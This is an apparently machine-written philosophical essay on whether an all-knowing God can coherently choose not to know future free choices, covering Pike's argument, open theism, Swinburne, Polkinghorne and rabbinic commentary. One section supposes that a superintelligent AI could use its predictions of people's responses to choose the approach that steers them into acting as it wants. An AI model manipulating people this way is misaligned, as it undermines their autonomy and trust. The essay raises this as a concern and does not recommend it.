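# Whether an all-knowing agent can coherently choose not to know the future

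## Why an all-knowing agent might want not to know

Some Jewish and Christian thinkers hold that God limits his own knowledge of the future so that people can act freely. On this view, God could know every future choice but chooses not to know some of them. The more common teaching is that God knows everything that will happen. The disagreement is part of a larger debate about divine foreknowledge and free will, which Augustine and Boethius took up in late antiquity. Critics of the idea that God limits his knowledge reply that such ignorance is impossible for him, that it would not make people freer, or that he could not maintain it.

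Suppose an agent can know today whether a man called Jones will mow his lawn tomorrow. Knowing would be no burden to the agent, and planners ordinarily do better with more knowledge, so the agent would need some other reason not to know. In the theological literature, that reason is mainly love. Open theism is the view that the future is partly open and that God does not know in advance how free choices will go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism* describes a God who wants people to love him by their own choice, which requires that they could also turn away. If knowing in advance what they would choose took away their power to turn away, God could have either the knowledge or their freely given love, but not both.

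### Omniscience, future contingents and freedom

Omniscience ordinarily means knowing every true proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* also lists narrower definitions, some of which would let a being count as omniscient even if there were something it didn't know. Richard Swinburne, for example, doesn't require an omniscient being to know future free actions. People who take this view usually define omniscience as knowing everything that it is logically possible to know. Rhoda (2008) observes in *Generic open theism and some varieties thereof* that the key issue is then whether there are any truths that nobody could possibly know.

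Bruce Langtry's looser definition of omniscience allows God to lack a piece of knowledge as long as no defect or limitation in his cognitive capacities prevents him from having it. A God who could see what Jones will do but does not look would be omniscient under this definition, but not under the ordinary one if there is already a truth about what Jones will do. Yujin Nagasawa requires only that a perfect being have the greatest consistent combination of knowledge, power and benevolence, so such a being might lack some knowledge if having it would make him less good.

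Omniscience is also distinct from infallibility. An infallible being cannot believe anything false, but it may have no belief on some questions, so a God who chose ignorance about Jones could still be infallible. A being is essentially omniscient if it could not fail to be omniscient.

A future contingent is a future event that present conditions leave open, such as a free choice not yet made. Rhoda's *Open Theism* gives the example of a sea battle tomorrow, which is contingent as long as the present state of the world and its laws allow both a future with the battle and one without it. If the admiral gives an irrevocable order just before midnight to attack, the battle stops being contingent at that moment, although it has not yet happened.

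Libertarian freedom requires that the agent could have done otherwise with the whole past held fixed. Alvin Plantinga's *Ockham's Way Out* counts a person as free in an action only if he has the power both to perform it and to refrain. Many philosophers instead count people as free when they act as they want to, even if earlier causes determined what they would want. On this view, God's foreknowledge poses no special threat to freedom, so God doesn't need to avoid it to preserve freedom.

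### Pike's argument

In his 1965 paper *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action*, the philosopher Nelson Pike argued that, on one traditional view of God's knowledge, that knowledge would limit what people have the power to do. This is hard to see at first, as Pike granted, because watching someone does not make him act. Swinburne (2017), in *In Defence of Open Theism*, calls Pike's argument a very clear version of an ancient one.

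*Boża wszechwiedza a dobrowolne działanie* (2008), an authorised Polish translation of Pike's paper, assumes that whoever knows something believes it, and that what he believes is true. It also assumes that God has existed at every past moment and has always had a belief about what each person would do. Finally, it assumes that omniscience is part of God's essence, so a being who acquired a single false belief would no longer be God, even if people still used that name for him.

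Last Saturday afternoon Jones mowed his lawn. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Eighty years before that Saturday, God existed and believed that Jones would mow his lawn on it.
2. God cannot believe anything false.
3. Suppose that on Saturday Jones had the power to refrain. Then he had the power to do something that would have made God's belief false, or would have brought it about that God never held the belief, or would have brought it about that God did not exist eighty years earlier, because whoever held that belief was wrong and therefore was not God.
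4. Jones could not make God's belief false, since a false belief in a being that cannot have one is a contradiction.
5. Jones could not bring it about that God never held the belief, since nothing anyone does on Saturday alters what someone believed eighty years before.
6. Jones could not bring it about that God did not exist then, since nothing anyone does on Saturday alters who existed eighty years before.
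7. So Jones did not have the power to refrain.

The conclusion about Jones and his lawn extends to every human action. Pike can think of no possibilities besides those in step 3, but he admits he cannot prove there are no others. To get from "Jones could not refrain" to "Jones did not act voluntarily", he adds the condition that a voluntary act is one the agent could have left undone. He notes a possible exception from John Locke, in which a man decides to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Pike suggests that anyone who accepts this exception should replace "voluntary" with "free" in the argument.

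The causes of the mowing play no part in any of this. God's belief need not have made Jones do anything.

Pike's argument also avoids a flaw in an older one. Augustine's friend Evodius told him that whatever God foreknew must necessarily happen, and asked how the will could then be free. Aquinas later found an ambiguity in arguments of this form. It is necessary that if God foreknows an act, the act takes place, but it does not follow that the act's taking place is itself a necessary truth, like a truth of arithmetic. Leibniz made the same reply. Pike accepts this logic but doesn't think it solves the problem. On his account, it is contingent that Jones mowed, that God believed he would, and that Jones could not refrain. Jones could not refrain because God's belief was already in the past, where nobody can do anything about it.

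Later writers often put the argument in a form that makes this explicit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), a truth about the past is "now-necessary" in the way that spilled milk is: nobody can do anything about it any more. Let *B* stand for "God believed eighty years ago that Jones would mow" and *M* for "Jones mows". Write N for "it is now-necessary that" and □ for "it could not possibly be otherwise that". Then, at any time before Jones starts mowing:

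- N(*B*), because the past is fixed.
- □(*B* → *M*), because God is infallible.
- Therefore N(*M*), because whatever follows necessarily from something fixed is itself fixed.

If *M* is already now-necessary, Jones cannot refrain from mowing, so on the libertarian account he does not mow freely. Philosophers broadly agree that this conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

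### The argument from prior truth

An older argument for the same conclusion does not involve God. If Jones mowed his lawn on Saturday, it was already true eighty years earlier that he would. If he could have refrained, he could have made false something that had been true for eighty years. Nobody can do that, so Jones could not have refrained. Aristotle discussed an argument of this kind in chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, and Richard Taylor published a modified version in 1962. The conclusion is called logical fatalism.

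Pike's argument depends on someone's past belief, while the argument from prior truth depends only on a proposition's having been true. Pike was unsure that "it was true eighty years ago that Jones would mow" has any clear meaning, except perhaps that anyone who had guessed so at the time would have guessed right. A belief is easier to place in time because it seems to be an ordinary, finished event in somebody's mind, whereas the supposed past truth about Jones is at least partly about next Saturday. This is one reason the argument from prior truth has far fewer defenders.

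Choosing not to know what Jones will do protects his freedom only if God's infallible belief would threaten it and the prior truth about his choice does not. If that truth were enough to deprive Jones of the power to refrain, God's ignorance would not make him any freer, because the truth would remain. Susan Haack and William Lane Craig deny that there is any such difference; they regard the argument from foreknowledge as the argument from prior truth restated in theological terms. If they are right, God's ignorance makes no difference, because either both arguments fail and neither threatens Jones's freedom, or both succeed and he is unfree whether or not God knows. The remaining possibility is that no truth about Jones's choice exists beforehand, in which case there is nothing for God to choose not to know.

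### Ways of rejecting Pike's argument

Pike did not claim that his assumptions were true, and he thought that a theologian could give up any of them. The main replies, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, are these:

- A. N. Prior, following a common reading of Aristotle, denied that statements about future contingents are true in advance, which leaves God with nothing true to believe about Jones's choice.
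- Peter van Inwagen accepts that there are such truths and denies that anyone could foreknow them.
- Boethius and Aquinas placed God outside time, so that he did not believe anything eighty years ago.
- William of Ockham held that God's past beliefs about the future are partly about the future, and so are not fixed in the way that the rest of the past is.
- Philip Swenson restricts what is fixed to those parts of the past that do not depend on the future, and God's belief about Jones depends on what Jones will do.
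- Luis de Molina, on one interpretation, denied that fixity passes from God's belief to the act that follows from it.
- Augustine, as David Hunt reads him, answered that a person can act freely without being able to do otherwise, since foreknowledge plays no part in why the person acts.
- Theological determinists deny that human beings have libertarian freedom in the first place.
- A theologian could also say, as Pike himself points out, that God is omniscient but not essentially so, or that God's knowledge does not consist of beliefs.

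### Three ways of not knowing

Believers in chosen ignorance can accept Pike's argument that an infallible belief about Jones's choice would take away his power to refrain, and conclude that God has no such belief. An agent could come to lack that belief in more than one way.

God might create a world in which nobody, including God, can know certain facts about the future. Rhoda points out that God could have had complete foreknowledge by creating a causally determined world, in which the starting conditions and causal laws would have settled everything that followed. On this account, God's ignorance is voluntary because he chose which world to create. Once that world exists, he cannot find out, for example, what Jones will do. Swinburne and the physicist and priest John Polkinghorne defend proposals of this type.

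God might instead decline to look, leaving unknown a future fact that he could know. In this case God could find out the answer to the question about Jones, and he has to keep declining to do so for as long as that remains true. The philosopher Dallas Willard suggested something similar, and an earlier version appears in the Or HaChaim, an eighteenth-century commentary on the Torah. Discussions of open theism can easily conflate the two ideas. Rhoda mentions open theists who believe that there is one actual future but that God "does not and perhaps cannot know it". What God has to do to remain ignorant depends heavily on whether he cannot know the future or merely does not.

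Suppressing knowledge means setting aside or forgetting what one already knows. By Pike's argument, it comes too late to preserve Jones's freedom. If God infallibly believed on Thursday that Jones would mow, that belief is part of the past by Saturday, even if God forgets it on Friday. Suppression might still serve some other purpose, such as letting God deal with Jones without drawing on what he had known. In a weaker form of suppression, God keeps the knowledge but does not have it in mind. Hunt has argued that such dormant foreknowledge is compatible with human freedom, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on omniscience says it is hard to understand how a being with so great a mind could be unaware of anything it knows.

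### Forecasts that can be wrong

The question of chosen ignorance also arises for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. It might predict people very well, and there might be good reasons for it not to make some predictions. Pike's argument does not supply one, because a superintelligence would not be omniscient and could make mistakes.

Pike explained why this matters in reply to Augustine and Friedrich Schleiermacher, who had compared God's foreknowledge to the way people foresee what others will do. Schleiermacher observed that close friends often know what the other will do, and nobody thinks this makes either of them less free. Pike imagines that Smith knows, on good evidence, that his friend Jones will mow the lawn on Saturday. Smith's belief is true, but it could have turned out false, because Jones had the power not to mow and did not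 use it. Pendergraft, in *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*, says that Jones's ability to do otherwise is unexercised when Smith has the foreknowledge, but unexercisable when God has it.

Greater accuracy would not make Smith's case equivalent to God's. Even if a machine has been right about Jones a million times, as long as its next forecast could be wrong, Jones can make it wrong by refraining. The machine's record might be evidence that causes beyond Jones's control determine what he does. Patrick Todd's *Foreknowledge requires determinism* attributes the threat to freedom in God's case to such causes, which would have to be in place for anyone to foreknow the act. But these causes would operate whether or not anyone made a forecast, so switching off the machine would not free Jones from them.

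The worry about a superintelligence is that it could use its forecasts to steer people. If it could tell how Jones would respond to each of a hundred ways of asking, it could choose the one that gets him to mow the lawn, or to sell the house, even though he would remain able to refuse. Molina attributed to God an infallible version of this knowledge, known as middle knowledge. On his view, God knows what each person would freely do in every possible situation and uses this in deciding what to create. Knowing only what will happen is much less useful for steering people because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is too late to prevent an event once one knows that it will occur. Hunt has nevertheless defended some uses for such knowledge. A machine's forecasts need not be infallible to steer people, since it can plan with forecasts that are usually right.

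An agent that wants to remain ignorant, whether a god or a machine, has to decide which kind of ignorance it wants. It has to specify what to leave unknown without learning it in the process. It also needs a reason to refuse freely available knowledge when the value of information (how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before deciding) seems to favour learning it. It then has to keep to its refusal, perhaps by self-binding, which means acting now so that it cannot or will not look later. It has to answer for the consequences of not looking, and show others that it really does not know. For an AI, these tasks concern its human models, meaning anything inside the system that represents people well enough to predict what they will think or do.

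## Creating a future that cannot be known

According to the most common proposal, God limits his knowledge by creating free creatures. Nothing in the past settles a free choice, so nobody can infer the future of a world with such choices from its present. On this account, God gives Jones the power to mow or not to mow and then cannot know which Jones will do until he acts, so God is not ignoring anything he could know.

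Open theists have a reason to prefer the idea that God created a future that cannot be known to the idea that he declines to look. Rhoda (2013) explains in *Open Theism and Other Models of Divine Providence* that they take God to have the greatest possible knowledge by nature. If he could know how Jones will choose, he would know it. His ignorance therefore has to come from the kind of world he made.

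### Swinburne's restricted omniscience

Swinburne developed a philosophical version of the proposal in *The Coherence of Theism* (1977; second edition 2016). He narrows the ordinary definition of omniscience to one he calls "attenuated", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A being with this attenuated omniscience knows every truth about the past and present, but only those truths about the future that existing causes already make inevitable. It might know the date of an eclipse a thousand years away but not whether Jones will mow his lawn on Saturday.

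Swinburne needs the narrower definition of omniscience to preserve God's freedom as well as ours. He holds that God is perfectly free, and that nobody can freely choose what he already infallibly knows he will do. *The Coherence of Theism* therefore denies that a person can be both omniscient and perfectly free, while his later book *The Existence of God* describes God as both. *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite* (2009) finds no real conflict between the two passages, since "omniscient" can carry the narrower sense in the later book, but it finds a new problem there. Swinburne argues that God probably exists partly because a being without limits is simple to suppose, and a restriction on what God knows looks like a limit.

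Swinburne's answer to an old puzzle about omnipotence helps to show what knowledge God would give up by creating free creatures. The puzzle is whether God can make a stone too heavy for him to lift, since either answer seems to imply that there is something he cannot do. Swinburne answers that an omnipotent being can have the power to make such a stone, or "universes too wayward to control", and stay omnipotent forever by never using it. Likewise, God could have the ability to make creatures whose choices he can't foresee without losing any knowledge. But in creating Jones he uses that ability, and from then on he is omniscient only by the narrower definition (unless there are no truths yet about what Jones will choose).

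Swinburne's 2017 paper explains why he thinks that nobody could have infallible knowledge of a free choice in advance. Nothing that exists on Friday settles whether Jones will mow on Saturday, so a belief based on Friday's evidence could turn out false. An infallible belief would have to come from the mowing itself, as a witness's belief comes from what he saw. God's belief on Friday would then be an effect of what Jones did on Saturday. Swinburne grants that this would solve the problem if causes could come after their effects. His argument that they cannot runs roughly as follows:

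1. Until an event has happened, a strong enough agent could prevent it.
2. An event that someone could still prevent cannot yet have fixed anything else.
3. On Friday, a strong enough agent could still prevent Saturday's mowing.
4. So the mowing cannot have fixed what God believed on Friday. If it had, an agent who prevented it would remove the cause of a belief that God already held.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. Swinburne holds that a strong enough agent could prevent a future event "whatever else might be the case at any other time", which must include the case in which God already infallibly believes that the event will happen. A believer in foreknowledge has little reason to grant this. Swinburne replies that anyone who denies it accepts fatalism.

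John Martin Fischer has suggested that God could get some infallible foreknowledge without backward causation. People sometimes have excellent evidence for an event that nothing yet guarantees, perhaps enough to make it 99.99 per cent likely. God could form the same belief from the same evidence and, knowing that he is omniscient and never wrong, conclude that the belief is certain. Swinburne objects that God cannot know what it is logically impossible to know, and that Pike's argument shows infallible knowledge of a free choice to be impossible. Another problem with Fischer's suggestion is that ten thousand independent forecasts, each 99.99 per cent likely to be right, will on average include one mistake. An infallible God would have to believe only the forecasts that come true, and he could not identify those from this kind of evidence.

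### Polkinghorne, Peacocke and Pinnock

Polkinghorne described God's ignorance of the future as a form of kenosis, or self-emptying. The term comes from Paul's letter to the Philippians, which describes Christ giving up his divine status to become human. Oord, in *Polkinghorne's Open and Relational Path*, quotes Polkinghorne as saying that creation involved "a kenosis of divine knowledge" as well as one of power. According to The Dish's *Being And Time* (2010), Polkinghorne called the knowledge God retains "current omniscience", meaning that God knows everything that exists, and the future does not exist yet.

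Polkinghorne (2006), in *Space, Time, and Causality*, starts from two principles that he thinks every theologian accepts, that God knows things as they really are and that God knows everything that can be known. Some physicists and philosophers, including Einstein, have believed in a block universe, in which past, present and future all exist equally and the passage of time is an illusion. In a block universe, God would see all of history at once, including what is future to us. Polkinghorne instead believes in a universe of becoming, in which the future does not yet exist. In that universe, the same principles imply that God does not know the future and that this is no defect in him.

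According to Polkinghorne, God's choice was to enter into a relation with a world of this kind. He contrasts his view with process theology, which follows the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead and holds that God is subject to time by metaphysical necessity. A process theologian can agree with Polkinghorne about what God doesn't know and still deny that God chose not to know it.

Polkinghorne's evidence that the future is open comes from physics. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and most physicists take this to mean that nothing determines the moment beforehand. The physicist David Bohm instead interpreted quantum theory deterministically, with every outcome settled by hidden quantities that people cannot discover. Polkinghorne accepts that choosing between these interpretations takes a philosophical decision. He favours openness because he thinks that what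 we can and cannot know is usually a good guide to what is there. If Bohm is right, God could predict atomic decay even though we cannot.

Arthur Peacocke, another scientist and theologian, had earlier set out a similar view in *Science and God the Creator* (1993), which says that God's omnipotence and omniscience are "self-limited". According to Peacocke, God has chosen to have no power over some areas, and may have made some systems whose future states are unknowable in principle, even to God. Peacocke's candidates are quantum events, certain nonlinear systems such as those studied in chaos theory, and human free will.

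The nonlinear systems are the weakest of these candidates. Humans cannot forecast a chaotic system for long, because a tiny error about the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless. But the standard equations for such a system are deterministic, so a God who knew the starting conditions exactly could predict its future. Peacocke therefore needs another reason to think that the future of these systems is open. Polkinghorne suggests that the equations only approximate a more flexible reality, though he admits that this view has been less popular than reading quantum theory as indeterministic.

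On Peacocke's view, God can still know the probability of every outcome, including the outcomes of free choices, and can influence the general direction of events. If Jones is 90 per cent likely to mow, God knows that he is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. J. Mawson holds the same view and recommends saying that God suspends judgment about what will happen while knowing how likely each future is. God can therefore predict the actions of free creatures very well but not with certainty, so he takes a risk in creating them, as Peacocke acknowledges.

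The Canadian theologian Clark Pinnock argues in "God Limits His Knowledge", his contribution to a 1986 volume on predestination and free will, that if God has given a creature the ability to decide how something will turn out, nobody can know infallibly beforehand how it will turn out. This is a more modest claim than the title, which suggests that God could know the future and holds back. opentheism.info describes the chapter as mainly about the type of sovereignty that God practises. Strange also reports, in *The Price of Internal Consistency?*, that Pinnock considers a future based on human decisions logically unknowable, but thinks God can still achieve his ultimate goals because he is competent to deal with whatever people do. In a 2003 lecture at the University of Calgary, Pinnock singled out "current divine omniscience" as the feature that made open theism controversial.

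The particle physicist Stephen Barr criticised Polkinghorne's version in a review described in First Things' *Polkinghorne on God's knowledge*. He repeats Augustine's point that our knowledge of what people did yesterday does not make those acts unfree, and says the same is true of God's knowledge of tomorrow's acts. This has force if God is outside time. But if God holds beliefs in time, it does not answer Pike's argument, which depends on the belief coming before the act. Our belief about what somebody did yesterday comes after the act and can be an effect of it.

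Barr has a stronger argument against the claim that God must know a changing world in a changing way. He points out that knowledge of smells is not smelly, so knowledge of change need not change. Polkinghorne does seem to assume that knowledge must resemble its object when he moves from "God knows things as they really are" to "God knows temporal things temporally". But he could drop that step and keep his conclusion, because if the future doesn't exist, there is no future for God to know, whether or not his knowledge resembles its object.

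Barr's remaining objection concerns relativity. Einstein showed that observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening at the same time, and that no observer is more right than another. If there is no universal "now", it is hard to say what "the future", as God faces it, consists of. Polkinghorne replies that judgments about simultaneity are always retrospective. An observer can only assign a time to a distant event after its light has arrived, so these disagreements concern events that are already past and are not evidence about whether the future exists. He adds that the universe has a natural frame of reference, the one at rest relative to the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Cosmologists use it when they give the age of the universe, and it might supply God's "now". This makes his view consistent with relativity. Barr is still right that physics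 gives no reason to prefer that view, and Polkinghorne himself says that relativity fits either view of time.

### No truths yet, or truths that nobody can know

People who agree that God can't know what Jones will do may disagree about whether there is anything to know. Gregory Boyd, Rhoda and Dale Tuggy think there is no truth yet about what Jones will choose. William Hasker and Peter van Inwagen think there is a truth, but that it is impossible for God to know it. Rhoda groups Swinburne with Hasker and van Inwagen.

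Rhoda argues that there are no such truths, starting from the principle that a contingent statement is true only because of something that exists. "Jones will mow on Saturday" would have to be true because of Saturday's mowing or because of how things are now. But Saturday's mowing does not exist yet, and the present state of the world, together with its laws and whatever God is doing, leaves open whether Jones will mow. So nothing makes either "Jones will mow" or "Jones will not mow" true.

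This leaves the question of what to call such statements. Tuggy (2007), in *Three Roads to Open Theism*, pictures time as a tree, with a single trunk for the past and present and a branch for each way that things could still go. Boyd, following Prior, says that "Jones will mow" is false if only some branches contain the mowing, because the statement means that the matter is already settled. Tuggy replies that people often make predictions without meaning this. A pundit who said that Hillary Clinton would win the presidency in 2008 need not have thought that her victory was inevitable. Understood as a plain prediction, the statement is neither true nor false until the matter is decided. On Tuggy's account, statements made on Thursday would come out like this:

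| Statement | Jones mows on every branch | Jones mows on no branch | Jones mows on some branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is settled that Jones will mow" | true | false | false |
| "It is settled that Jones will not mow" | false | true | false |
| "Jones will mow" | true | false | neither |

On Tuggy's account, a God who knows every truth would have no belief on Thursday that Jones will mow, but he would still be omniscient in the ordinary sense, because it is not yet true that Jones will mow. The account has a logical drawback, since it gives up the rule that every statement is true or false. "George W. Bush either will or will not win the election in 2000" was true in 1998, because he won or failed to win on every branch, but if the result was still open in 1998, neither half of the statement was true. William Lane Craig objects that the same fact, snow on Christmas Day, makes true both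 a forecast on Christmas Eve and a report on Boxing Day, so the forecast must have been true when it was made. Tuggy answers that where the outcome depends on a free choice, there is no such fact until the choice happens.

Someone with no interest in God could ask whether Tuggy's tree is the right picture of time. Tuggy stresses this because critics suspect that open theists gave up truths about the future just to escape Pike's argument. *Perils of the Open Road*, a critique of both Tuggy's and Boyd's accounts, maintains that the argument against foreknowledge explains the turn to open theism as much as any positive case does. That may be so, but why people adopted the picture doesn't affect whether it is right.

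Hasker keeps the rule that every statement is true or false but changes the definition of omniscience. His God never believes anything false, and knows every truth that it is logically possible for him to know at the time. Tuggy compares this to saying that a being is omnipresent if it is everywhere except in the places where nothing could be. We would take that as an admission that the being is not everywhere. Hasker points out that most theologians also limit omnipotence, because a morally perfect God cannot lie. Tuggy thinks the two cases differ, because it is obvious that perfect goodness excludes lying, while it takes a long and disputed argument to show that foreknowledge excludes freedom.

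Todd (2014) makes a related complaint in *Against Limited Foreknowledge*. The fatalist argues that God knows everything and that, if he does, nobody is free. Hasker and van Inwagen infer from our freedom that God does not know everything. Todd points out that their reply implies that the fatalist's argument is flawed but doesn't identify the flaw. They still need to explain how there can be a truth that a perfect knower has no way of knowing. Todd develops the most promising explanation he can find for them and concludes that it makes matters worse, because the supposed truths then look even more clearly ungrounded, meaning that nothing in reality seems to make them true.

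*A philosophical defence of limited foreknowledge open theism* (2025) defends Hasker's side against Todd. It uses a version of the branching tree with a "thin red line", which marks the one branch that will turn out to be actual. The other branches remain possible, so Jones can still refrain, but "Jones will mow" is true now if he mows on the marked branch. The paper argues that such truths can meet a suitable grounding requirement. It also replies to Benjamin Arbour, who argued in 2013 that Hasker's view leads to logical fatalism.

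A consistent model of the marked branch removes the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't explain why God can't see the mark. Swinburne's argument about causes suggests an explanation. Perhaps "Jones will mow" is true because of what Jones will do, much as "Jones mowed" is true because of what he did. God can know about the past because past events have had effects, and Saturday's mowing has had none by Thursday. Rhoda would object that an event which doesn't exist yet cannot make anything true. But on the view of time that many open theists hold, past events don't exist now either, and Craig presses this point against them. They can reply that there is a single past and many possible futures, but believers in the red line deny exactly this. Hasker's position therefore seems to me defensible, though unlike Tuggy's it requires God not to know some truths.

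The difference matters for the claim that God limits his knowledge. If Tuggy or Boyd is right, God knows every truth, and he limited the number of truths about the future. Only Hasker's view implies that creating free creatures leaves God ignorant of something true.

### Whether God limits himself

Swinburne held that God limits his own knowledge by choosing to remain free and to make others free. Fouts (1993), in *Divine Self-Limitation in Swinburne's Doctrine of Omniscience*, concludes that this position contradicts itself.

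The claim that God's ignorance is self-imposed is hard to sustain for his own future acts. Swinburne's God has always existed and has always been perfectly free, and a perfectly free being cannot know what it will freely do. So God has always been ignorant of some of the future, and never had complete knowledge to give up. If freedom is part of his nature, he could not have had that knowledge even if he had wanted it.

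Fouts doubts, however, that God would be as ignorant of his own future as Swinburne says. A being who always acts rationally and knows his own character and purposes should sometimes be able to predict what he will do. Swinburne answers that God cannot do evil and must do the best action when there is one, so his behaviour is predictable to that extent. But God will often face several equally good actions, or an endless series of good actions, each less good than another. In those cases his reasons do not settle what he will do, and he can't know it beforehand.

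The claim that God limits himself is easier to defend if it covers only the acts of creatures. This fits Swinburne's 2017 wording, in which God's omnipotence "prevents" him from knowing what he will choose and "allows" him to create free creatures whose choices he will not know. God did not have to create Jones, so he did not have to be in a position where Jones's choices were beyond his knowledge.

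God could therefore have avoided being ignorant of Jones's choices. Whether he also limited his knowledge depends on what "limiting" means. Before God decided what to create, he didn't know what Jones would do on Saturday, because he had not yet decided whether Jones would exist. If he had then chosen a determined world, he would have known its future by making that choice. Instead he made Jones free, and so he stayed ignorant. He lost no knowledge by this, but he did choose to forgo knowledge he could have had, just as someone who declines an inheritance forgoes money without becoming poorer.

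One might also defend the claim that God chooses to be ignorant of his own acts. *The Coherence of Theism* first treats God as a person in the ordinary sense, who could abandon his powers but doesn't. Such a God could presumably give up his freedom too, so his continuing ignorance of what he will do would be voluntary. But Swinburne then considers a God who would not be the individual he is without his omnipotence, and who therefore cannot lose it. If God's freedom belongs to him in the same way, he cannot give it up and the defence fails. Since this second view of God is closer to what most theologians believe, it seems better to concede that God does not choose to be ignorant of his own acts.

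Rhoda says that God could have brought about a world with a complete, determinate history, and chose not to. Swinburne, replying to a similar thought, says that denying human free will would not restore full omniscience to God, because God's own future choices would remain unknown. If God made a determined world but kept his freedom to intervene, he would know what would happen if he left it alone, but not whether he would intervene. To have complete foreknowledge, he would also have had to settle all his own future actions in advance.

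### What God chooses

God, then, chooses what kind of world to create, and his ignorance of the future follows from that choice. Similarly, a man who tosses a coin to decide who bats first could have placed it heads up on the table and known which side was showing. He tosses it to be fair, which means he can't know the result until it lands. It would be odd to say he is hiding the result from himself.

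Jones's case is stronger than the coin's. If Pike's argument is sound, there is no possible world in which God infallibly believes beforehand what Jones will freely do. Had God made a Jones whose every movement had sufficient causes, he would have known what Jones would do on Saturday, but that would not have been knowledge of a free choice. So when God creates a free Jones, he passes up a world in which Jones makes no free choices for him to be ignorant about. He does not pass up knowledge of how Jones will freely choose, because he could not have had that knowledge in any world.

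God keeps choosing not to know, in the sense that his ignorance lasts as long as he leaves Jones free. J. L. Mackie argued in 1955 that a God who gave creatures powers independent of him would no longer be omnipotent. Swinburne answered that this follows only if God can't take the powers back, and asked why God should give any that he couldn't take back. If God can revoke Jones's freedom, he can end his uncertainty about Saturday at any time by making Jones mow. He would then know what Jones was going to do, but not what Jones would have chosen.

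This is a weaker kind of chosen ignorance than the phrase "God limits his own knowledge" suggests. Here God makes Jones free and therefore cannot know what he will do, so the ignorance results from Jones's freedom and does nothing to protect it. People who say that God gives up foreknowledge so that we can be free usually imagine that the ignorance comes first and makes the freedom possible. But God's ignorance could be what leaves Jones free only if there were something about Saturday that God could find out and doesn't.

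## Declining to look at a future that could be known

Some writers believe that God could find out today what Jones will do on Saturday but chooses not to. On this view, the answer already exists, and Jones is free because God doesn't look at it.

### The Or HaChaim on God's regret

In Genesis 6, God sees how wicked people have become and regrets having made them. Readers have long asked how God could regret something he had foreseen. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *And the Lord regretted* retells an early rabbinic story in which a heretic puts this question to Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korcha. The rabbi asks whether the heretic celebrated his son's birth, although he knew the boy would die one day. The heretic says he did, and the rabbi answers that God likewise rejoiced at the creation and grieved when the time came to grieve. On this account, God could have known everything all along and still felt regret.

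Chaim ibn Attar, the eighteenth-century Moroccan rabbi who wrote the Or HaChaim, reconciled God's knowledge with human freedom by proposing that God can choose not to know what people will do. He started from Maimonides, who held in the twelfth century that God, unlike a person, is one with his knowledge. Maimonides concluded that human beings cannot understand how God knows what they will do, but insisted that they still choose freely. Abraham ben David, a contemporary critic known as the Raavad, complained that a scholar should not raise a question he cannot answer. He suggested that God knows our choices roughly as an astrologer does, without deciding them. Ibn Attar sided with Maimonides and tried to explain what is mysterious about God's knowledge. He argued that God can keep a thing from his own knowledge whenever he likes, while a person cannot choose to stop knowing what he has learned.

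Ibn Attar proposed that when God created humanity, he kept from his knowledge all the sins that people would commit. He found support in Numbers 23:21, where God is said not to have seen iniquity in Jacob. His first reason was that God is good and does not dwell on evil, but he thought this insufficient, since God needs to know what people will do and what will come of it. His second was that the wicked would otherwise plead compulsion. A thief could say he had to steal because God had known he would, even though God never decreed it. Yeshivat Har Etzion treats this second reason as the fundamental one. It fits ibn Attar's strong view of freedom elsewhere in the commentary. There he explains that Reuben, trying to rescue his brother Joseph, had him thrown into a pit of snakes and scorpions because wild animals kill only people whom God has condemned, while men with free choice can kill the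 innocent.

The English text in hebrewbible.app's *Комментарий к Берешит 6:5* continues the story to the flood. When God looked at his creation and found it very good, he saw only the deeds of the righteous. He later chose to look at the deeds of the wicked, since he could hardly punish deeds he had not seen, and he regretted having ignored them for so long because of what he saw.

If God's knowledge compels people, then in this version of events it compelled the righteous, whose deeds he did foresee. Leaving the wicked without an excuse therefore also means that the righteous deserve no credit. God also went on ignoring sins after people had committed them. Ignoring a theft that has already happened cannot make the thief any freer, so at least some of this ignorance must have had another purpose.

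It is unclear whether ibn Attar's God declines to look or suppresses what he knows. In the text at hebrewbible.app, God ignores knowledge he had "previously acquired". By Pike's argument, ignoring it would come too late to free anyone. In the translation Rabbi Michael Abraham gives in *The Question of Divine Foreknowledge and Free Will 1 (Column 299)*, God prevents himself from ever knowing what he would otherwise have known. This suits ibn Attar's purpose better, since a thief could still plead compulsion if God had known about the theft in advance and then suppressed that knowledge.

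### Willard, Bilezikian and Clarke

The American philosopher Dallas Willard came to a similar idea by thinking about prayer. In *Can We Change God?*, an extract from *The Divine Conspiracy* (1998), he recalls a childhood theology in which God was a "great unblinking cosmic stare" who had to know everything whether he wanted to or not. Two Bible stories changed his mind. In Exodus, Moses talks God out of destroying the Israelites after they worship an idol. In 2 Kings, the prophet Isaiah tells King Hezekiah he is going to die. Hezekiah prays, and before Isaiah is halfway out of the palace, God sends him back with a promise of fifteen more years. Willard compares prayer that changes nothing to a family ritual in which children ask for weekend money every Friday, knowing their parents have already decided whether to give it.

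Both stories are about God changing his plans, and an open theist who thinks the future is unknowable could use them too. Willard went further in two emails, which the theologian Roger Olson published in Patheos' *R.I.P. Dallas Willard (and Was He an Open Theist?)* (2013). In 2000 Willard wrote that omniscience, like omnipotence, concerns what God can do, and that God "does not know everything he can know". In 2009 he wrote that he firmly accepted God's power to know absolutely everything, and that God lacks no knowledge that he needs or wants. He also said that no thoughtful reader would call him an open theist, but Olson thought the label fitted.

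In the 2009 email, Willard compares God to an administrator who leaves some matters to his helpers and would soon ruin the operation if he didn't limit what he knew and did. An administrator has reasons for this that God lacks, such as a shortage of time. People may also work badly when they feel watched or when he keeps stepping in. But God could know what his helpers were going to do without making them feel watched or stepping in.

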